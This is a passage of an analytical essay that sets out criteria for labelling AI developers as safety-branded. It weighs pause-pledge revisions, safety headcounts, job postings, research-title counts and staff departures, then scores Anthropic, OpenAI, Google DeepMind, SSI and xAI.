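Companies' wording has changed most clearly in their promises to pause AI development. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied safeguards to what its models could do. For example, if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would add stronger protection against misuse and theft. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says Anthropic also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original policy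 as requiring Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Anthropic dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. The new version of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic also committed to publishing a list of safety goals that it called "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

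Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its staff had found it hard to tell when a model crossed a threshold. By early 2026 its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge. The company could therefore no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

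Anthropic also wrote that governments had moved slowly and that no single company could meet the strictest requirements. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reports.

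The competitive argument is weak by itself, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 and promised to pause anyway. Anthropic's argument about governments is more persuasive. It had expected that by the time its models reached the harder levels, the world would see the danger and governments would help with safeguards that one company couldn't manage. That mostly hadn't happened. But Anthropic withdrew its promise when nobody else was pausing, which is when a promise to pause matters most.

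Other companies have also weakened their safety commitments. OpenAI changed its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Google DeepMind had "effectively voided" its pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own. The institute reports no explanation from Meta. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, like Anthropic's Dario Amodei, has suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, according to Semafor.

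Each company can defend its new wording, but the combined effect is worse than any of them intended. If every developer will be strict only when its rivals are, one careless company can release the rest from their promises. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Hassabis said he would support a pause, but no company offered to go first. The institute points out that their support depends on several companies, in both the United States and China, stopping together on terms everyone can verify.

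On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The company acted unilaterally, nine months after dropping its pledge to do so. The pause is narrower than the old pledge, which also covered training. A coder should record Amodei's essay as messaging and any delay that follows as conduct.

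### Whether public claims bind a company

Some people accept that safety marketing is partly self-interested but still think it is useful, because outsiders can hold a company to what it has said. The institute's panel takes this view and urges the public to remind companies of their promises, especially the promise to pause.

Within months of Anthropic publishing its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks, and GovAI counts 11 other companies that have now done so. Those frameworks became a basis for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Companies that never intended to publish a framework may now have to, partly because Anthropic published one voluntarily.

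Public promises also help critics, who could see what Anthropic gave up in February because it had written the promise down. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was affecting discussions inside companies, and he took the rising number of replies as a sign that the companies cared. The replies are mixed evidence, though. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reported that Meta was the only American company not answering. By July 2026 Meta had answered, but xAI had stopped.

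Each company writes its own standard and can rewrite it. Anthropic's February policy was version 3.0, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, was already version 3.4. Anthropic drew some criticism for dropping its promise to pause, but it still came top of the index that summer and went public in November. The laws that grew out of these frameworks mostly require companies to publish their plans, so the promise to pause, the most demanding part, remained voluntary.

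Legal enforcement works only for claims that somebody can check. Anthropic is subject to SB 53's ban on misleading statements, and its shareholders can now sue if it misleads investors. But American courts often dismiss such suits when a statement is too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. "Safety at the frontier" would be hard to disprove, unlike Anthropic's claim that one model costs 40 per cent less to run than another.

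Anyone classifying developers should record slogans and specific promises in separate columns. Slogans are enough to show that a company has a safety brand, but a specific promise can also show that the company risked embarrassment or financial loss to build that brand.

However, scoring companies on whether they keep their promises would bias the results. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta could all lose points for weakening a pledge to pause, while Mistral has published no safety framework and so has no pledge to weaken. The labelled companies would look worse partly because they had promised more, and their rivals could protect their scores by promising nothing. A fairer outcome measure would apply the same test to every company, such as whether it has ever delayed a model because its safeguards were not ready.

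## Safety staff and research output

Under this criterion, a company counts as safety-branded if it devotes a large enough share of its staff, or of its published research, to preventing harm from AI. A coder might prefer this to relying on a company's own safety claims, because keeping safety researchers on staff costs more than adding a claim to a website.

For staff, the formula is:

safety share = safety staff ÷ total staff

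A company with 50 safety researchers among 1,000 employees has a safety share of 5 per cent. But companies rarely publish how many safety researchers they employ, and coders can reasonably disagree about whom to count.

### Who counts as safety staff

The narrowest count of safety staff includes only researchers who work on catastrophic risks, such as losing control of an AI system. A wider count adds content-safety staff, who stop a chatbot from producing abuse or encouraging self-harm, and security engineers, who protect the company's systems from intruders. The widest count also includes people who spend only part of their time on safety work.

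Suppose a small developer employs 1,000 people and a large one employs 4,000. The small one has 50 catastrophic-risk researchers, 30 content-safety and security staff, and 50 engineers who spend a fifth of their time on safety. The large one has 80, 400 and 1,000 people in the same three groups.

| People counted | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk researchers | 50 (5%) | 80 (2%) |
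| Plus content-safety and security staff | 80 (8%) | 480 (12%) |
| Plus part-timers, by hours worked on safety | 90 (9%) | 680 (17%) |
| Plus part-timers, as whole people | 130 (13%) | 1,480 (37%) |

The small developer leads on the narrowest count and trails on the other three. The large developer's share ranges from 2 to 37 per cent depending on which count is used, with the same staff in the same jobs.

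Any sensible rule for counting safety staff would include the OpenAI vacancy described in Axios' *Help wanted* (2026), which is for a researcher in biological and chemical risks with a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. Joe Carlsmith's job at Anthropic is harder to classify. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explains that he was joining the company to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. That work could affect whether a very powerful model is safe, but it also shapes an ordinary product. Carlsmith's own concern about AI risk shouldn't decide the matter, because counting people by their concern would measure their beliefs rather than their work.

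Total headcount, the denominator, is also hard to compare across companies. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) point out in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that Anthropic and OpenAI employ their own salespeople, while Google's existing sales organisation sells Gemini. A count of Google DeepMind's staff therefore leaves out salespeople, while a count of Anthropic's includes them. xAI also advertises for its own data labellers, whom its rivals mostly hire through contractors. Dividing by research staff would remove some of these differences, but companies don't usually publish that number either.

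### Published headcounts

The best-known estimate comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026), Olson wrote that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and called the figures behind the comparison "a rough estimate".

The exact figure in circulation comes second-hand from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column. It reports that Olson counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. It also notes that the counting method is undisclosed and that nobody has defined a safety role. Without a definition, a second coder can't repeat the count, so the figure is enough to show that the share is probably small but not to rank the companies.

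Mentat also gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. If those figures come from the same count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them, fewer than OpenAI alone. That would surprise most people who think of Anthropic as the safety company. It could be true, or OpenAI's figure could include content-safety staff whom the other figures leave out.

The Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2026 index could have produced a better count. The institute asked companies to list every team focused mainly on technical safety research, separate product safety from longer-term research, and give the approximate number of full-time technical staff, counting each person once. Only Z.ai gave a number, reporting "10+" people in a Safety Center that works on immediate product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards.

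OpenAI named two leaders and listed eight subteams and projects. Anthropic named four teams "and more", and Meta also named teams without giving their size. The published table shows no answer from Google DeepMind to this question. xAI did not return the survey, and the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. That fits the report of two or three people, although a company that doesn't answer questions tends to leave little evidence.

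Based on the survey alone, a rule that required only a named team for technical safety research would count Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Z.ai as safety-branded and leave Google DeepMind as "unknown". If the rule also required longer-term research, Z.ai would drop out, but Meta would probably stay because it mentioned alignment, the work of making a model's goals match what people want, in its reply. Few people would call Meta safety-branded, so this threshold is too low. A higher threshold would need staff numbers, which the companies didn't give.

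### Job postings

Several people have used public job adverts to estimate companies' priorities. Denain and Hutcheson, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, collected open roles in early March 2026. Research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share in sales and related work had risen from 17 to 31 per cent at Anthropic and from 18 to 28 per cent at OpenAI.

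Denain and Hutcheson's analysis of job vacancies has no safety category, so it gives a coder only an upper limit. Research vacancies make up 12 per cent of Anthropic's open roles, and safety research can account for no more than that. Denain and Hutcheson also warn that vacancies show the people a company wants, not the people it has, and one advert might lead to ten hires or none.

*Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* uses an AI coding agent to sort vacancies at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind by function, and finds the most safety roles at Anthropic. Its safety category combines AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering, and OpenAI's vacancies in it were mostly for ordinary security work. Alignment and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) count as research, so the safety total would leave out a researcher trying to detect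 deception in a model.

The same analysis reports that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't publicly hiring. That may be a mistake, because FirstIn's *OpenAI hiring trends*, a record of job listings, shows an OpenAI advert for an alignment researcher that had been open for two years by August 2026. Another, for a researcher in robustness and safety training, had been open for 3.2 years. OpenAI may hire continually through these adverts, or it may not have found suitable candidates. A coder who counted each advert as a new safety job every month would record a large number of jobs from only two adverts.

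The job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, has listed 39 open roles at Anthropic and 28 at Google DeepMind. For these two companies, it includes only jobs in AI safety, policy and security. This is some evidence that Google DeepMind has safety teams, despite its blank survey answer. However, the board's editors choose the roles, and policy jobs can include lobbying.

Safety hiring at Anthropic and OpenAI could be compared more reliably. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* offers a daily archive of both companies' job postings and a database that includes companies' total staff. Two coders could apply a written definition of a safety role to the same archived adverts and compare their answers. This would still measure vacancies rather than staff, but it would measure them consistently.

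### A count of research titles

Published research is another way to estimate safety effort. In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) used it to test a ranking, common in his social circle, that puts Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. He collected the titles and dates of 59 OpenAI blog posts from 2016 to 2025, 86 Anthropic posts from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023.

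Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, estimated from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to a yes or a no. This is simple, but it loses information. Ten titles with a 40 per cent safety probability each would count as no safety research, although the estimates imply about four safety items.

He then fitted a trend for each company using a piecewise-linear spline regression with a binomial response. The response is binomial because each item is either a yes or a no, and the regression estimates the chance of a yes at each date. The trend is a series of straight segments joined end to end, so it can change direction but can't jump.

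Anthropic's safety share fell steadily, OpenAI's rose, and Google DeepMind's rose slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023, and that someone judging Anthropic and OpenAI only on their current output might rank them equally.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Finke's 90 per cent confidence intervals overlapped or nearly did. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year. If three of six posts in one year were about safety, the 90 per cent interval for that year alone would run from roughly 22 to 78 per cent. The regression narrows this by using neighbouring years, but its estimates are still uncertain because there are so few posts.

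Finke says the study's biggest fault is that it counts every item equally, even though items mean different things at different companies. OpenAI seems to set a higher bar for a blog post than Anthropic does, and adding a paper to an index takes less than putting a post on the front page. He suggests using research papers in future and weighting them by the number of authors. He also admits that Anthropic's safety work may not have shrunk, because the teams behind products such as Claude Code may just have started publishing more.

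A reader found a more damaging problem. Finke's program didn't search Anthropic's separate alignment blog, the only place many of the company's safety posts appear. Suppose Anthropic's main site carried 20 posts in a year, eight of them about safety, and the separate blog carried another 20, all about safety. Including the blog would raise the safety share from 40 per cent to 70 per cent. OpenAI launched an alignment blog only in December 2025, according to its reply to the Future of Life Institute, so the omission probably lowered Anthropic's share more than OpenAI's. Finke said he would need to make a second version.

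Another reader objected that no list of publications could answer the question. Companies keep most of the research that improves their best models secret but readily publish safety work, so safety makes up a larger share of their published research than of all their research. For example, if a company does 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects and publishes 10 of each, its published safety share is 50 per cent, but its real share is 10 per cent. At Google DeepMind the bias may go the other way, because it also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots.

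Finke's result is a reason to doubt the usual ranking, but not to rank the companies equally. A coder who labeled companies by his trends would be rewarding them partly for where they publish their blog posts.

### Computing power and AI agents

Staff numbers are also becoming a poorer measure of effort because AI agents are doing more of the work. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour the company's employees worked.

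Suppose ten of a company's 100 employees work on safety. Each of the ten runs 15 agents, each of the other 90 runs five, and every person and agent works the same hours. The company then has 600 agents, or six per employee. Safety staff are 10 per cent of the employees, but they and their agents make up 160 of the 700 people and agents, or about 23 per cent. If the other employees each ran more agents than the safety staff did, the safety share of the work would be below 10 per cent. Headcount still matters, since Wilmers and colleagues find that human attention now limits how much the agents can usefully do.

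Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes measuring computing power, and lists its allocation as one of three numbers that AI developers should report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026.

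Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic argues computing power is among the easiest inputs to verify. The company also plans to let outside evaluators check such figures. That would make the measure better than a columnist's headcount, but the 6 per cent share for safety work is one company's estimate for one week. The share would also fall whenever a company started a large training run. If safety work used 6 units out of 100 and a new run added another 100, the share would halve to 3 per cent even though the safety team's work had not changed.

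### Dissolved teams and departures

Outsiders can't count safety staff, so many people track departures instead. OpenAI has had the most visible departures. It disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people, in May 2024, and its AGI Readiness team that October. Fortune (2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that nearly half the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August 2024. Intelligibberish's *The Guard Dog and the Fortune Teller*, a polemical article, adds that OpenAI later dissolved a third team, Mission Alignment.

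When a company dissolves a team, its members may leave, or they may do the same work under another manager. OpenAI's list of eight safety subteams and projects in 2026 suggests that it reassigned or replaced at least some members of the teams it dissolved. Because a company can rename a team quickly, a coder should try to track how many people do safety work.

More people left in autumn 2026. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had quit and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants. Days later, *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that three dismissed researchers believed their firing could discourage colleagues from raising concerns or working with independent experts. If OpenAI has about 200 safety staff, losing these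 three lowers the count by 1.5 per cent. If the researchers are right, most of the harm comes from the effect on their colleagues, which a headcount does not measure.

Some of those who left OpenAI went to Anthropic. The best known is Jan Leike, who co-led Superalignment and complained when he left that OpenAI put "shiny products" ahead of safety. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reports an analysis by the investment firm SignalFire, which found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to one.

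Some of those moves were probably judgements about safety by people with inside knowledge, but the ratios don't separate them from the rest. SignalFire counted engineers of all kinds, and Nolan gives other reasons for joining Anthropic, including researchers' autonomy, flexible working and the popularity of its coding models. The ratios also don't show how many people moved, since 11 to one could mean 110 people against ten or 11 against one. Both companies kept most of their recent hires, 78 per cent at DeepMind and 80 per cent at Anthropic. Google DeepMind also reportedly enforced noncompete clauses of six to 12 months on some researchers, which would delay some moves and might prevent others.

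Keenable's later list, *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025*, shows less of a one-way flow. It records 33 publicly reported moves between five companies up to 27 August 2026. Meta hired a wave of OpenAI researchers in mid-2025, and a year later people were moving to Anthropic and back to OpenAI. The list omits unannounced moves, so it overrepresents famous researchers.

People have left Anthropic over their concerns too. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research there, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril", Intelligibberish reports. He wrote that employees constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation drew far more attention, left over concerns that AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

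Coxon, however, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*. Because he was not safety staff, a count of safety staff departures would leave him out even though he left over safety, while including a safety researcher who left because of a long commute. A rule about departures therefore has to specify whether people are counted by their job or by their reason for leaving. If it uses reasons, coders have to judge whether those reasons are sincere, as they do with founders.

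Resignations are poor evidence for comparing companies. If xAI has only two or three safety researchers, it can't lose many, and people who never expected their employer to be careful have little reason to resign when it isn't. A public resignation from Anthropic may partly show that the company hires people who care enough about safety to resign over it.

### A share or a count

A coder who has reliable staff numbers still has to choose between counting safety staff and calculating their share of all staff. Using the share favours small companies such as SSI, which is tiny and secretive and might claim that nearly all its staff work on safety. Large companies have the advantage on a count because they can hire more people. The large developer in the invented example above ranks higher by count, with 80 catastrophic-risk researchers to the small developer's 50, but lower by share.

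The choice between counting safety staff and calculating their share of all staff should depend on what the coder wants to know. The share indicates how much a company prioritises safety over its other work, while the count indicates how much safety work it can do. Some of that work doesn't grow with the company. If testing a model for help with biological weapons takes 20 people at any company, that is 4 per cent of staff at a company of 500 and 0.4 per cent at a company of 5,000.

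A share can also fall for reasons unrelated to safety. Mentat notes a report that OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it doubled and still had 200 safety staff, its share would halve, even if all the new employees worked in sales. For a safety label, a share of research staff seems the fairest choice, because it compares safety researchers with the people whose work they are supposed to keep safe. A coder should still record the count beside it, since one safety researcher on a research staff of five makes up 20 per cent but can't do very much.

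### Whether staffing is already conduct

Some people would object to labelling companies by their safety staff and research output. Hiring safety researchers is one of the main things a careful company does, and AI Safety Index scores already reflect safety research, so comparing the labelled companies' scores would be circular.

The case for treating staffing as a label is that researchers are an input. Managers can ignore them, give them too little computing power or fire them. Whether companies with more safety staff have fewer accidents is therefore an open question, and studying it requires grouping companies by staff. One reader of Finke's study argued that the world would be slightly safer if no AI company had a safety team, because it would then be easier to get the companies shut down. A person can believe that and still accept the headcount as a measure of effort rather than results.

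On balance, staffing is closer to conduct than to branding. A company decides on it every year and pays for it, and most customers never learn the number. A study can still use staffing to label developers as safety-branded if its outcome measure excludes staffing and research, and if the coder counts the staff before the outcome period begins. For example, a coder could count safety researchers on 1 January 2025 and compare serious incidents during 2026. If the coder counted at the end of 2026 instead, a company that hired 50 researchers in response to an accident could earn the label because of that accident.

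## Applying the criteria together to four contested companies

A researcher who doesn't want the label to depend on one kind of evidence can code all five criteria and combine the results. They have to decide how much evidence a company needs for a yes on each criterion, and how many yeses it needs to count as safety-branded.

Each criterion has a strict version and a loose one. A company gets "yes" for meeting the strict version, "partly" for meeting only the loose one, and "no" for meeting neither. "Unclear" means the evidence needed to decide isn't public.

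| Criterion | Yes | Partly |
|---|---|---|
| Founding documents | Safety or harm is part of the stated purpose | Care about harm is part of how the company works |
| Founders' beliefs | A founder publicly gave AI's dangers as a reason for starting the company | A founder warned of catastrophe, but the motive is missing or doubtful |
| Legal form | People with no personal financial stake, and with a duty to a mission about AI, choose most directors | The company has benefit status, or such people choose some directors |
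| Messaging | Safety is the main claim on the home or about page | Safety is one claim among several |
| Staff | A published count puts safety researchers at a tenth or more of research staff | The company names a team for long-term safety research |

"At founding" covers a company's first three years. This is longer than the one-year limit suggested earlier for founders' statements, because a start-up rarely has much structure or staff to examine after one year. The longer window also includes OpenAI's 2018 Charter and Dario Amodei's 2023 explanation of why he left OpenAI. "Now" means early December 2026 and covers only documents still in force and founders who still help run the company.

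In the next table, the first entry in each cell is for the founding period and the second is for now.

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | SSI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founding documents | Yes / yes | Yes / partly | No / no | Yes / yes | No / no |
| Founders' beliefs | Yes / yes | Yes / partly | Partly / partly | Yes / yes | Partly / partly |
| Legal form | Partly / partly | Yes / yes | No / no | Unclear / unclear | Partly / no |
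| Messaging | Yes / yes | Partly / partly | No / partly | Yes / yes | No / no |
| Staff | Unclear / partly | Unclear / partly | Unclear / unclear | Unclear / unclear | Unclear / no |

Several of these entries are close calls. Anthropic's legal form is rated only "partly" because its board and employees can obstruct the Trust's choice of a fourth director. OpenAI's documents are rated "partly" because its mission line no longer mentions safety and outsiders can't tell whether the Charter's promise to step aside still stands. Its founders are also rated "partly" because Musk and Sutskever have left, and Altman's public statements show his fear of AI more clearly than his reasons for starting a company.

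The staff row is the weakest. Nobody has published a usable count for any company's early years, and no company has published one since.

### Four ways to combine the criteria

To get the label, a company needs five yeses under an all-five rule, three under a three-of-five rule and one under an any-one rule. The fourth method is a graded score from 0 to 5, with one point for each "yes", half a point for each "partly" and nothing for "no". An "unclear" counts as anything from 0 to 1, so a company with unclear entries gets a range. Google DeepMind, for example, now gets half a point for its founders, half for its messaging and 0 to 1 for its staff, so it scores 1 to 2.

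These are the companies that get the label if "unclear" counts as "no".

| Rule | At founding | Now | Now, if "partly" counts as "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | None | None | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Any one | Anthropic, OpenAI, SSI | Anthropic, OpenAI, SSI | All five companies |
| At least three | Anthropic, OpenAI, SSI | Anthropic, SSI | Anthropic, OpenAI, SSI |

The graded scores are:

| Company | Score at founding | Score now |
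|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.5 to 4.5 | 4 |
| OpenAI | 3.5 to 4.5 | 3 |
| SSI | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 to 2 |
| xAI | 1 to 2 | 0.5 |

The all-five rule can't currently distinguish between the companies, because none can get a yes for staff until it publishes a headcount. SSI is the only company that could still pass by publishing more information, because its two missing yeses are both rated "unclear". Each of the others has a "partly" or a "no" in a row other than staff.

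The any-one rule works tolerably well if only a full "yes" counts. If "partly" also counts, all five companies qualify as safety-branded, and so does Meta, because it named a safety team in its survey reply. The rule is then too broad, because Meta and xAI are not what people mean by safety-minded companies.

The three-of-five rule seems the most sensible of the yes-or-no rules but, like the graded score, it assumes that the five criteria are separate pieces of evidence. For SSI they mostly aren't, because its entries for documents, founders and messaging all depend on one web page of fewer than 250 words. If a coder allowed only one point per document, SSI would keep one point for the page and perhaps half a point for the warning Sutskever published while he was at OpenAI. Its lowest possible score would fall from 3 to 1.5, and it would lose the label under the three-of-five rule.

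Equal weights are also hard to defend. A company can change its about page in an afternoon, whereas OpenAI needed 18 months of negotiation to change its legal structure. A coder could therefore give legal form double weight, but would have to choose the weights before seeing any conduct scores. Otherwise they could easily find weights that give a favourite company the classification they want.

### OpenAI and the choice of date

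OpenAI met three of the five criteria at its founding and meets one now. Under the three-of-five rule, the date of assessment alone therefore determines whether it counts as safety-branded.

OpenAI's one remaining yes is for legal form, which few people have in mind when they call the company safety-minded or deny that it is. If the OpenAI Foundation's own stake in the company counts as a financial interest, that entry drops to "partly" and OpenAI has no yeses left. It would then fail the any-one rule too, although its score would fall only from 3 to 2.5. OpenAI does better under a graded score than under a count of full yeses because its evidence is now spread thinly over all five criteria.

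A researcher could avoid the problem by letting the label change during a study. In a comparison of safety incidents from 2018 to 2026, they could label OpenAI safety-branded in some years and put it in the comparison group in others. But they would need a date on which the label lapsed. If OpenAI met the founders criterion because of what Musk said at the launch, it stopped meeting it when he left the board in 2018. If Sutskever's presence was enough, it stopped in May 2024. About six years of OpenAI's conduct would therefore be grouped differently depending on which founder the researcher used.

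The fairest date for labeling a company, when comparing labels with current scores, is just before the period in which assessors measured conduct. The researcher should publish the result for the founding label alongside this one, because OpenAI is large and well known enough that readers might suspect the researcher of choosing the date to suit the answer.

### Google DeepMind and the choice of entity

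For Google DeepMind, the safety-branded label could apply to the original DeepMind laboratory, to the unit formed by its 2023 merger with Google Brain, or to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Before the merger, DeepMind scores 0.5 to 1.5, almost entirely for Legg's early warnings. The merged unit, Google DeepMind, scores slightly higher because its website now mentions safety. However, Google Brain had its own founders, and a coder has to decide whether to count their views too. If the rule required a majority of founders, DeepMind's three might not be enough for the merged unit to meet it.

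Alphabet does worse, with a "no" for every entry except staff. Page and Brin did not found Google because of AI's dangers, Alphabet's shareholders elect an ordinary board, and its main business is advertising.

There is a good argument for labelling Alphabet anyway, because it makes the final decisions, and a cautious laboratory offers little protection if its owner can overrule it. But someone comparing Gemini with Claude usually wants to know about the people who build Gemini. If only parent companies could get the label, no division of a large company could qualify, however its staff behaved.

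A study can label the entity that makes the decisions it scores. That entity is Google DeepMind for the tests that researchers run on a model, and Google for lobbying, because Google employs the lobbyists. An overall grade that mixes tests and lobbying has no single correct entity, so the researcher can use Google DeepMind's label by default and check whether the result changes with Google's label.

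A minority stake in a safety-branded company shouldn't make the investor safety-branded too, because a coder can't learn much from the stake about how the investor runs its own laboratory. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that Alphabet had put money into SSI, and Google holds about 13 per cent of Anthropic's stock. Alphabet therefore owns part of both companies that pass the three-of-five rule today, and all of one that fails it.

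### xAI and SpaceX

xAI's difficulty is that its evidence consists almost entirely of one man's opinions. Musk warned about AI for years before he founded the company, but xAI dropped its benefit status, makes no safety promises on its own pages and appears to have almost no safety researchers.

Some people would call xAI safety-branded on Musk's record alone. He has more control over xAI than most chief executives have over their companies, so his beliefs ought to matter more.

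The same fact is a stronger argument against the label. Founders who fear AI but whose laboratory does little about it can often blame a parent company, a board or impatient investors. Musk has much less of an excuse, because he could have kept the benefit status or hired 50 safety researchers if he had thought it important. He may sincerely believe that a truth-seeking AI is safe by design and doesn't need a separate safety team, but his word would still be the only evidence xAI could show a coder.

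SpaceX has owned xAI since February 2026, so coders again have to decide which entity to label. By the principle used for Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Grok should carry the label for anything it decides. If a coder labels SpaceX instead, Musk's warnings about AI fall outside the founding window, because he founded SpaceX as a rocket company long before he made them. If the window opens when a company starts its AI work, SpaceX's opens in 2026 and the warnings count again, but as old statements about a different project. A careless count of SpaceX's safety staff would also include rocket safety engineers.

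The choice hardly affects the result today. xAI scores 0.5, and SpaceX scores 0 or 0.5 depending on the window. The choice matters more for older conduct, because before February 2026 xAI made its decisions as a separate company.

### Safe Superintelligence and missing evidence

SSI gets three yeses and two unclears at both dates. It is only two and a half years old, so its founding period hasn't ended yet. All three yeses are based on statements by the company or its founders, because its short history provides little other evidence.

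Ilya Sutskever, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024, a month after Sutskever left OpenAI. They planned a "straight shot" to safe superintelligence, with no other releases on the way, so that the company would never have to rush out a product to keep up with rivals. In one paragraph on its website, SSI promises to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, which it says will let it "scale in peace". SSI doesn't explain there how anyone would tell whether safety was still ahead.

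SSI raised $1 billion in September 2024 from backers including the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital, according to Business Day (2024). Gross, then the chief executive, said the company wanted investors who would let it spend "a couple of years" on research and development before bringing its product to market. That round valued SSI at $5 billion. By February 2025 the company was negotiating funding at a valuation of more than $30 billion, Fortune (2025) reported, though it had no revenue. It raised another $2 billion that April at a valuation of $32 billion.

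SSI has not published its legal structure. Capital Brief, summarising a Reuters report from the time of SSI's first funding round, described the company as a traditional for-profit business, unlike OpenAI. This suggests a "no" for legal form but doesn't settle it, since a benefit corporation is also a for-profit business. If SSI has no special structure, its protection from commercial pressure depends on Sutskever and on his investors' patience.

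Both came under some strain in 2025. Meta offered to buy the company, and Sutskever refused. Gross left for Meta. In an announcement quoted by The American Bazaar, Sutskever said that Gross's time at SSI had ended on 29 June, and that he himself was now formally chief executive and Levy was president. Sutskever later said that Gross had "in some sense" accepted Meta's offer, had been able to cash out much of his stake, and was the only person at SSI to join Meta.

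The refusal is probably the best evidence that Sutskever means what he says, because selling would have made him very rich at once. It isn't conclusive, because a founder who expected SSI to be worth far more than $32 billion would have refused too.

Sutskever described these events in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Asked whether SSI still planned a straight shot, he answered "Maybe". His two reasons for changing course were that superintelligence might take a long time to build (he estimated five to 20 years) and that people might need to see powerful AI at work before they could understand it. He compared this to talking about old age while young, when no description is enough. He now put more weight on releasing AI gradually, and said that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release.

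Patel also argued against the original plan on the grounds that aircraft and the Linux operating system became safer largely because people used them, found the failures and fixed them. He couldn't see why AI would be different. Sutskever largely accepted this. He described a superintelligence as something like a gifted 15-year-old, able to learn any job but knowing few yet, and said it would have to learn by trial and error after its release.

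That is a big change for a company whose safety case was based on staying out of the market. A coder who labelled SSI based on its release plan would now have to enter "unclear". The entry for its documents stays the same only because the table's criterion depends on purpose, and SSI's purpose hasn't changed.

Patel also asked several times what SSI would do differently to make superintelligence safe. Sutskever replied that it had a different technical approach but gave few details. His main idea is that current models generalise badly, needing far more examples than people do and performing worse in unfamiliar situations. He suggested that poor generalisation may also cause some alignment failures, because a model that learns human values unreliably will also pursue them unreliably. He favoured building AI that cares about all sentient life, but conceded that this might not be the best goal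 after Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs.

If Sutskever is right about generalisation, the research that makes SSI's models safer will also make them much more capable. The staff entry would therefore be unclear even if SSI published a list of names. A generous coder could count nearly all of SSI's roughly 50 employees as safety researchers, while a sceptical one could count none of them, on the grounds that every AI company wants better generalisation.

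### Nvidia's investment and the August rumours

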